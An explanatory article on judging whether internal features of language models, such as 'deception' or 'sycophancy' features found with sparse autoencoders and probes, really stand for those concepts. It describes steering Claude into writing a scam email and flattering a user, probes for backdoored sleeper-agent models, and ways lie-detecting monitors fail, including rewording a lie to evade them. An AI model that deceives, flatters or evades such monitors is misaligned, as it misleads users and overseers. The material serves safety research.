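# When an Internal Representation of an AI Model Counts as Safety Relevant

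## What does it mean to call an internal representation safety relevant?

A safety-relevant representation is a pattern inside an AI model that researchers connect with a way the model could cause harm. The term is used in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Researchers look for patterns that correspond to concepts such as lying, flattery or biological weapons, and name each pattern. Developers hope to use the named patterns to monitor models in use, examine them before release and change how they behave.

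### Activations, features and probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called the layer's activation. The individual numbers, or neurons, are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model encodes more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still count this as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

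Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a weighted mix of neurons, that they take to stand for a concept. Definitions differ in how much they require. Barez and colleagues require that a feature predict the concept and have a causal effect on its expression. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature only as a subspace of the model's representations, and require further evidence to establish whether it means anything.

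The main tool for finding features without deciding in advance what to look for is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is active:

f(x) = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the model's activation, and w and b are the weights and bias (a single number) that the SAE has learned for that feature. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Let x = (2, −1, 3), w = (0.5, 1, 1) and b = −2. The dot product w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, giving 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. Adding the bias leaves 1, so the feature is active with strength 1. For a different token with x = (1, 0, 1), the dot product is 1.5, adding the bias gives −0.5, and the encoder outputs zero. The bias acts as a threshold,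 so this feature is active only when the dot product exceeds 2. Some newer designs, such as the JumpReLU SAE, learn an explicit threshold for each feature instead of relying on the bias.

The second half of the SAE, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero for any given token. Training doesn't assign meanings to the features, so a person or another language model has to read texts on which a feature is active and write a short description, called the label.

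To build a probe, researchers choose the concept first, collect examples with and without it, and train a classifier that uses the activations to tell the two sets apart. A linear probe uses much the same arithmetic as the encoder above, with weights fitted to the examples. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, since the later layers may not depend on it.

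Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by altering the feature and observing how the model's output changes. They can add or amplify the feature while the model runs, which is called steering, or remove its contribution, which is called ablation.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "safety-relevant features" comes from research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Earlier SAE work had mostly used much smaller models, and the researchers undertook the project partly to test whether the method would scale.

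The researchers called a feature safety-relevant if it was "plausibly connected" to ways in which AI systems may cause harm. Their examples included features for:

- security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code
- bias, from slurs to subtler forms
- lying, deception and power-seeking
- sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear
- dangerous or criminal content, such as the production of biological weapons.

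"Plausibly" sets a low bar. For example, a longer list in the appendix includes labels for references to the computer game Universal Paperclips (under dangers of AI) and for text that expresses an opinion or stance on a topic (under deception). Claude wrote most of the labels in that list.

The researchers could not read through millions of features, so they searched for the ones they wanted by giving the model a prompt about a concept and looking at which features were most active. Many of these concerned punctuation or particular words, so the researchers often used several prompts on the same concept, kept the features that were active on all of them, and discarded those that were also active on contrasting prompts. Claude wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. The researchers found the unsafe-code feature by fitting a classifier to a small set of secure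 and vulnerable programs.

A search of this kind finds only features that the searchers think to look for and that the dictionary contains. The 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

They then checked the candidates by reading texts drawn from the 20 that activated each feature most strongly, and by steering with a number of the features. When they set the unsafe-code feature to five times its highest value in the SAE's training data, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security bug. When they set the sycophantic-praise feature to five times its maximum, Claude called a user a genius for inventing the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, it had replied that the saying was old and well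 known.

These results are good evidence that the features are connected to the behaviours, but weaker evidence about what the features do in ordinary use. The researchers noted that they usually had to steer a feature outside its observed range to get an interesting effect. They had also found, for other features, that texts fit a feature's label less well when they activate it more weakly, so the 20 texts with the strongest activation make the label look more accurate than it is.

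The researchers distinguished between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying", and wrote that the mere existence of such features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. A model trained on many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots can be expected to represent all three. The researchers added that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety. In its public summary, Anthropic explained that the presence of the sycophancy feature does not mean Claude will be sycophantic, "but merely that it could be".

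Heap and colleagues (2025) give a further reason for caution. They report that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often get automatic labelling scores similar to those from trained models.

### Two claims in one name

Someone who calls a feature safety relevant is claiming both that the feature tracks the concept in its label and that the concept's presence at that point in the model's processing bears on harm. The second claim can be false even when the evidence for the first is excellent.

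The scam-email feature from the 2024 list is active on texts such as offers of a share in millions of dollars, so it appears to track its concept. If a user pastes in a suspicious email and asks Claude whether it is genuine, the feature is active and its label is right, but nothing harmful is happening. Anthropic presumes that the feature helps Claude recognise such emails and warn people about them. An alarm based on this feature, meant to catch the model helping fraudsters, would go off when people targeted by a scam ask Claude to check an email.

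But when the same feature was set to ten times its maximum, Claude drafted a scam email it would normally have refused to write. So whether the concept is relevant to harm depends on who wrote the text, what the model is about to do with it, and what the person reading the signal wants to know.

It is sometimes unclear which of the two claims is wrong. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude four harmless questions about itself, including "How are you doing?", and removed the features that were also active on a question about the weather. They list twelve of the remaining features, one of which was labeled as being about AI becoming self-aware, escaping human control and threatening humanity. The label may be too narrow, or the concept may be present for an innocent reason. The researchers suggest, for example, that the model may use it when explaining that it is trained to be harmless. Philosophers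 who study representation also require more than correlation before they accept even the first claim.

### Three uses, three kinds of evidence

The evidence needed depends on what someone wants to do with the feature. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case had something been different). Evidence of one kind is not enough to support claims of the next kind. Their running example is a model's refusal of requests. If activations in a layer predict refusals, a researcher may say that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that effect for the conditions tested, but cannot call this *the* refusal mechanism or expect the intervention to work against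 new attacks.

**Monitoring live traffic.** A monitor reads activations while people use the model and flags suspicious exchanges. It needs a correlation between activations and bad behaviour that holds up on real traffic, including harmless text that resembles bad behaviour, such as fiction about liars. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears, such as a certain year in the prompt. The experimenters compared activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They used the difference as a probe, which separated triggered from ordinary behaviour almost perfectly, although they had built it without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The result does little to explain what causes the model to misbehave, but a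 monitor doesn't need that explanation. The experiment doesn't show whether the probe would work as well on a model that nobody had trained to have this flaw.

**Supporting an audit finding.** An auditor examines a model and reports on it, often to inform a decision about release. The auditor can use a feature to choose which transcripts to read, and a rough correlation is enough for that. Reporting that a model gave a false answer *because* a deception feature was active requires stronger evidence, since it implies that the answer in that case would have been different without the feature. Joshi and colleagues consider such counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. They add that labels written by language models are at best evidence of correlation, since they predict when a feature will be active but don't confirm what it does. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend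 probes for early detection and triage, but not as a basis for judging whether a model is safe.

**Changing behaviour by steering.** A developer who wants a model to flatter less needs to know what happens when the flattery feature is turned down, on realistic prompts and at strengths that leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact. The feature's accuracy as a detector doesn't establish this. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe classified well but steering along the same direction did not reliably change what the model did. A feature may also be useful for changing how much a model flatters but poor at detecting when it does so.

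### Scoring a detector

The evidence for alarms consists of a few standard measures. Suppose a detector scores 100 answers from a model and flags those above a threshold. Careful checking has established which answers are lies, and this verdict is called the ground truth.

| | Lies | Harmless answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

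Suppose a detector flags 16 of 20 lies and 8 of 80 harmless cases. Its *recall*, or true-positive rate, is the share of lies that it flags, which is 80%. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, which is 10%. Its *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are lies, which is 16 of 24, or about 67%. Precision falls as lies become rarer in the sample, even if the other two rates stay the same.

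All three figures change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more harmless answers. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random harmless answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table's 20 lies and 80 harmless answers form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. If the lie scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator still has to pick a threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in recall at the false-positive rate the operator will accept.

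In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured only part of this, and for other features. They had another Claude model rate about 1,000 activations each of four features with plain meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (a clean match). This measure, which they called specificity, is close to precision because it is based on whether the concept is present in texts where the feature is active. Their counterpart to recall was sensitivity, or how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. They found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept, and they left it to future work apart from a basic check of the bridge feature in several languages. They reported neither measure for the safety-relevant features, so their results do not show how many lies a monitor built on the deception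 features would miss.

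## What has to be shown before a representation can be said to stand for a concept?

Recall and precision measure how well a feature's activity agrees with a verdict about each text. They do not establish whether the feature stands for the concept in its label, because the agreement may come from something that happens to accompany the concept in the test data, such as a topic or a tone.

Researchers also use "representation" in stronger and weaker senses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares its uses in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy and sorts them into three levels. In the weakest sense, common in machine learning, an internal state represents anything on which it statistically depends. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stronger sense also requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or be in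 a format that later stages could read. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain enough information to identify an object, but not in a format that a simple decoder can read without further processing. In the strongest sense, the state must also affect what the system does.

Baker and colleagues think each level suits different research and don't call any of them the right one, but they describe how the weakest sense fails to account for definite content and for error. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one depends equally on an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, so in that sense it represents all of them. A feature that is active on stories about swindlers might likewise represent lying, crime or talk of money. As for error, someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the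 right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents the object's position, even though their internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns them into experiments on language models. One of her examples imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher needs to know what it takes for an activation to represent a word's part of speech, and to represent it wrongly. Harding proposes three criteria:

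- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

She calls these building blocks for a theory of representation, and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

The measure of information is the amount by which the activation h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

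I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If half of a set of statements are lies, the uncertainty about any one of them is 1 bit. If the activation lets a reader tell lies from honest statements with 90% confidence, and the reader is right 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activation carries about 0.53 bits of information. A probe's average loss on new examples, in the same units, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a probe with a low loss is enough to meet this criterion because it shows that the activation carries at least a certain amount of information.

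To test whether a model uses information about a property, the experimenter alters the activation so that probes for that property become less certain while probes for other properties give nearly the same readings. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in the way expected from losing it. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Without information about whether the subject is singular, it should choose the two verbs about equally often. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence that the model uses information about number. Because nobody knows how the later layers read the activation, Harding requires the alteration to make every plausible probe for the property less certain. Experimenters can only approximate this, by training several probes.

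To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter does the reverse, changing the activation until the probes give the true value. If the output improves, the original activation was wrong. In the BERT example, the experimenter would change the activation for "waltzes" until the probes classify it as a noun instead of a verb. Misrepresentation explains the original output only if BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. Harding distinguishes this from a case in which the activations carry no information about parts of speech, so the model has no representation that could be wrong.

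### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe meets only the information criterion, because the model's later layers may not use what the probe reads. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of probing classifiers, part of an online scheme for grading claims about the insides of models, compares a probe to a test of whether a drug binds to a receptor, which doesn't show that the drug affects the patient.

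High accuracy may not even show much about the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that when activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The paper introduces control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Its control task for part-of-speech probes randomly gives each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags from the real task and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

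The results below are for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

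Other researchers accept the need for a baseline but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random tags make the task unnatural and rather easy. For example, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but it has only one tag in the control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so that accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning sign but a poor measure of how much information the activations hold.

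A control is most informative when it tests for the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to separate internal states that led to success from states that led to failure. A probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the text and predicting the usual success rate there, so the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the real probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. A deception probe could similarly rely on topic if, for example, most of the lies in its training set were about money. Training a control probe on labels shuffled within each topic would show how well a probe can score using topic alone.

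### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, largely agrees with Harding about information and use, but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. On Yetman's account, a state represents something if it meets four conditions. The state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the thing (behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances), and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

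Harding makes the possibility of error a test for representation because an account of representation should help explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that the accuracy of a representation doesn't settle whether behaviour succeeds. A traveller who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost, while a driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do well by keeping to them. Yetman sees no reason to make the possibility of error a test, since accuracy and error explain nothing until someone knows how the system uses the representation. Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to one task. A map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

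Harding's tie to a task, along with a measure of how good the outputs are, gives a standard of error. Such a standard is otherwise hard to find. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that an observer may think a model's internal state is false, but if the model is predicting the next tokens well, it has made no error by its own standard. Mutual information doesn't provide a standard of error, because it measures only how closely two things vary together. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network whose task involves judging whether faces show the same expression. When part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to say that it misrepresents them, and this may help to explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

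Yetman's account applies across tasks and still allows for representations that are wrong. Both positions are useful for detecting lies. Suppose a model tells a buyer that a used car has never been in an accident, when it has. If an internal state marks the sentence as true, the model has made a mistake, and Harding's test should reveal this, because correcting the state should change the answer. If the state already marks the sentence as false, there is nothing to correct. The model's representation is accurate but its answer is still false, so a false answer is not in itself evidence of a false representation.

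### What a lie detector needs

Distinguishing lies from mistakes in this way requires an internal state that marks statements as true or false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling such a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. One reason the paper gives for measuring a model's beliefs is to detect deception.

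Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on matters the model should know. Without it, there would be little reason to think that the state is related to truth. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell developed in 2023 to find out what models believe. The original datasets contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but no negations. When the philosophers added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on other negations. A lie detector built on such a probe would mistake honest denials for lies.

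The same result is a failure of coherence. If a sentence gets a high reading, its negation should get a low one, and a paraphrase that preserves the meaning should not change the reading. Otherwise, rewording a lie could hide it from detection. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the claim that it is and the claim that it isn't shouldn't both get high readings. Coherence alone doesn't show that a representation stands for truth, since what most Westerners believe may be just as coherent.

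Uniformity requires that one way of reading the state work across subjects. Developers have to train a lie detector on statements whose truth they know, but they want it for statements whose truth they don't know, so it has little value unless it generalizes to the second kind. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity in current models. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

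The model must also use the state as a belief. If it labels sentences true or false but the labels don't affect its answers, a mismatch between label and answer doesn't show that it lied. Marks and Tegmark tested this by switching a model's activations from "true" to "false" and checking whether it then misjudged statements. Such tests are harder to interpret for belief than for grammar. Changing a noun from singular to plural should change the verb, but true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, which will behave quite differently. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant here, because any representation of truth can assign the wrong value to a statement.

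### Grading the claims

The conditions so far support claims of different strength. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, distinguish six levels:

1. *Representation*: some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a predictor that doesn't see them.
2. *Accessibility*: a decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance.
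3. *Identification*: the researchers have recovered the feature's own direction, leaving only its sign and scale open.
4. *Functional substitution*: the model behaves as before when a rebuilt version replaces its activations.
5. *Causal deployment*: intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that the researchers claim.
6. *Mechanistic faithfulness*: the account correctly predicts the results of interventions that the researchers did not use to develop it.

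Harding's information criterion belongs at the bottom of this scale, while her tests for use and misrepresentation are meant to establish causal deployment. Shi and colleagues stress that the levels don't form a chain of logical implications. For example, researchers may be able to read a feature's value without having identified its direction.

A claim that a concept is accessible also has to specify the kind of decoder. Shi and colleagues show why with two features stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature equals 1 when present, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. A linear decoder can account for at most half of the variance in either feature, however rare the two are. A nonlinear decoder that treats positive values of h as the first feature and negative values as the second errs only when both are present. It accounts for 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about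 95% when p = 0.05. A failed linear probe for deception would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* grades claims by how well the evidence supports them, in five tiers: Proposed, Causally suggestive, Mechanistically supported, Triangulated and Validated. A claim counts as Proposed once someone has defined it, drawn a testable prediction from it and measured something. For Causally suggestive, researchers must show that removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing a random component of the same size. Mechanistically supported also requires showing that the component can produce the behaviour largely by itself and that removing it affects unrelated behaviours much less. Triangulated requires agreement between methods with different assumptions, and Validated requires a complete account within a stated scope.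 One of the few examples in the Validated tier is a small network that does modular addition.

The two schemes can assess the same feature differently, for example when steering it reliably changes behaviour but it doesn't reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. On Shi and colleagues' scale, this feature has evidence for causal deployment but not for identification. Mechanistic Validity bases its verdict on the weakest kind of evidence, and unreliable measurement keeps a claim at Proposed. Shi and colleagues' scale is more informative for someone who needs only one kind of evidence, such as a developer who wants to steer. Mechanistic Validity's single verdict helps prevent readers from accepting an impressive demonstration in place of missing tests.

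Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features places most of them at "Proposed" and the strongest close to "Causally suggestive". It rates the evidence as weak in all five areas the scheme covers. SAEs trained from different random starting points share few features. Researchers rarely check whether a feature stays inactive on inputs that resemble the concept but are not examples of it.

The case study especially criticizes how researchers confirm labels. They usually show that the texts on which a feature is most active match its label. But whoever wrote the label did so by reading those texts, so this check is circular. Independent confirmation would come from another method that predicts the concept before anyone looks at the feature's activations. Checking a wider range of texts, as Templeton and colleagues did for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, partly addresses the problem. The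 case study reviews typical practice without new experiments, and it allows that many of the features may be real.

### What would refute the label "deception"

Suppose an SAE has a feature labelled "deception" because the texts on which it is most active show people deceiving one another, and someone claims that it stands for deception in general, including the model's own. For each criterion, the table gives an observation that would count against this claim. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions concern truth, so their entries adapt them to deception.

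| Source | Criterion | Observation against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harding | Information | On new texts, the feature predicts deception no better than a control with labels shuffled within each topic. |
| Harding | Use | Removing the feature changes the rate of deception no more than removing a random direction of the same size. |
| Harding | Misrepresentation | The model overlooks lies in dialogues where the feature is inactive, and activating the feature never corrects its answers. |
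| Yetman | Robust behaviour | The feature's effect on deception disappears after small changes to the prompt. |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Accuracy | The feature doesn't separate lies from honest answers about facts that the model plainly knows. |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Coherence | The feature is active on the lie "The car has had no accidents" but not on "The car is accident-free". |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Uniformity | The feature is active on lies about cars but not on lies about whether a program passed its tests. |
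| Shi and colleagues | Identification | A second SAE, trained from a different random starting point, has no similar feature. |
| Shi and colleagues | Functional substitution | The model stops deceiving when the SAE's rebuilt activations replace the originals, so the SAE has missed something that deception depends on. |
| Shi and colleagues | Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts that the model will admit to the accident once the feature is off, and in new cases it still lies. |
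| Mechanistic Validity | Specificity | The feature is just as active on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases. |

The remaining levels and conditions add no new rows. A feature that fails Harding's use criterion also fails Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition and Shi and colleagues' causal deployment, on the same evidence. At least for this feature, failing the information criterion also rules out the two lowest levels of Shi and colleagues' scale.

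Some of these results would show that the label is wrong without showing that the feature represents nothing. If the feature is as active on novels about swindlers as on the model's own lies, it may still represent something that the model uses, such as people misleading one another. A more accurate label would then correct the claim, but it would not fix an alarm that relies on the feature to catch the model's own lies.

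If removing the feature has no effect, it may still represent deception, because many features may each contribute a little and others may make up for the loss. The evidence against the feature is stronger if amplifying it also fails to produce deception. Mechanistic Validity accepts that failure as a refutation, along with a poor match in a second SAE. It rejects a third test, whether the feature is inactive on deceptive text, as circular because the feature was defined by its activations. But the test isn't circular if the texts are new and the people judging whether they are deceptive can't see the feature's activations.

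An operator who monitors live traffic can accept a feature that a second SAE doesn't reproduce if it detects deception reliably, but not one that fails the tests of specificity or uniformity. An auditor who wants to report that the feature made the model lie must also show that the model hadn't just made a mistake. The tests of use and robustness matter most for a developer who wants to reduce deception by turning the feature down.

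## How do features get their labels, and how often are the labels wrong?

All of these tests start from a label. An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing labelling failures, points out that there is no set of correct labels to compare them with. Researchers instead judge a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active.

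### From activating texts to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source procedure that several later audits reuse or adapt. It has three steps:

1. *Collect.* The researchers run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. Some features hardly ever are. In an SAE with 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, about 15% were never active in the sample.
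2. *Describe.* A second language model reads 40 short passages in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description.
3. *Score.* A judge, also a language model, receives the description and a set of passages, and tries to predict where the feature is active.

One feature, for example, was active on passages such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The second model described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

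The choice of passages affects the label. If the second model is given only the passages with the strongest activation, it tends to write a concise, specific label that fits weaker activations poorly. If it is given passages from the whole range, the label may be too broad to be informative. A feature whose strongest activations all concern con artists might be labeled "financial scams" by the first method and "people and their intentions" by the second.

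### Four ways to score a label

The oldest method is *simulation*, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023. The judge uses the label to predict how strongly the feature is active on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use only a few passages per feature.

In *detection*, the judge uses the label to decide whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. The two methods catch different mistakes. For example, a label that names the right words but leaves out their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

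*Intervention* scoring tests what the feature does to the model's output. The researchers have the model write text with and without the feature amplified, and the judge estimates how probable the label is after reading each text:

S = average log p(label | text with the feature amplified) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

If the judge gives the label a probability of 2% after the altered text and 0.5% after the ordinary text, the difference in log probability is ln(0.02/0.005), or about 1.39. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat itself, which is easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare scores only between interventions of equal strength.

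The methods can give conflicting results for the same feature. Amplifying one feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words related to reputation, but the passages in which the feature was active had no simple description, and the feature's detection score was only 0.6. The methods' scores correlate moderately with human ratings of how well labels fit passages. Across 81 labels, the rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

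### The first strict audit

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Of the about 300,000 neurons GPT-4 had labelled, roughly 1,700 had a simulation score of at least 0.8. The researchers drew 300 at random from that group, so they tested only labels that had scored highest.

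For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. If the label was right, the neuron should have been active on all of them. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid and removed the rest.

As predictions of when a neuron would be active, the labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the test strings that matched its label, and only half of the sampled strings on which it was active matched the label. Precision and recall swap when the neuron is used to detect the concept, so as a detector it had an average recall of 64% and an average precision of 50% on these test strings.

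The labels were far better than chance, since randomly paired labels and neurons scored zero on a combined measure of precision and recall. But they contained errors that a reader would not expect. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence and inactive on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 neurons, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (correlation −0.1).

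Huang and colleagues use an invented case to explain how a bad label can get a good score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's simulation score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The label's mistake affects the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share n of all passages contain it, the chance of this is

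1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the scorer has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of detecting the mistake. Otherwise, the label can get a perfect score. A test that samples equally from the things the label covers would include "2001" half the time and give the label a precision of 0.50. The same kind of mistake could go undetected in a "deception" label on a feature that is active only on investment fraud, because few random passages contain any other kind of deception.

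The researchers also checked whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. In one task, GPT-2 XL had to name a country's capital. They replaced the values of selected neurons with the values those neurons take for a different country, and checked whether the answer changed to that country's capital. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activity closely tracked the concept worked much better, so the poor results were due at least partly to the labels.

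Some labels are too vague to be right or wrong. Over 30% of the labels in the GPT-4 collection contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues ask whether that example covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. A label such as "content related to deception" would similarly not make clear whether sarcasm, bluffing or a surprise party counts.

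### Errors in SAE labels

SAE features are meant to be easier to describe than neurons, but their labels can be wrong in similar ways to neuron labels. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) mentions a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score, although it also covers many phrases on which the feature is inactive.

In other cases the label names a meaning, but the feature responds to spelling. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", even in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was also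 active on a photographer's exposure settings, so an alarm for dangerous substances that used it would go off on photography advice.

Other labels matched how their features behaved. A different coffee feature responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. A feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" was active on such text, and amplifying it made the model's output sadder. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their work shows what kinds of error occur but not how common they are.

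### High scores from random networks

A label can also be accurate without revealing much about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The random versions had learned little or nothing from text. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features.

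The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained versions scored higher in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared. Labels for that version scored close to chance.

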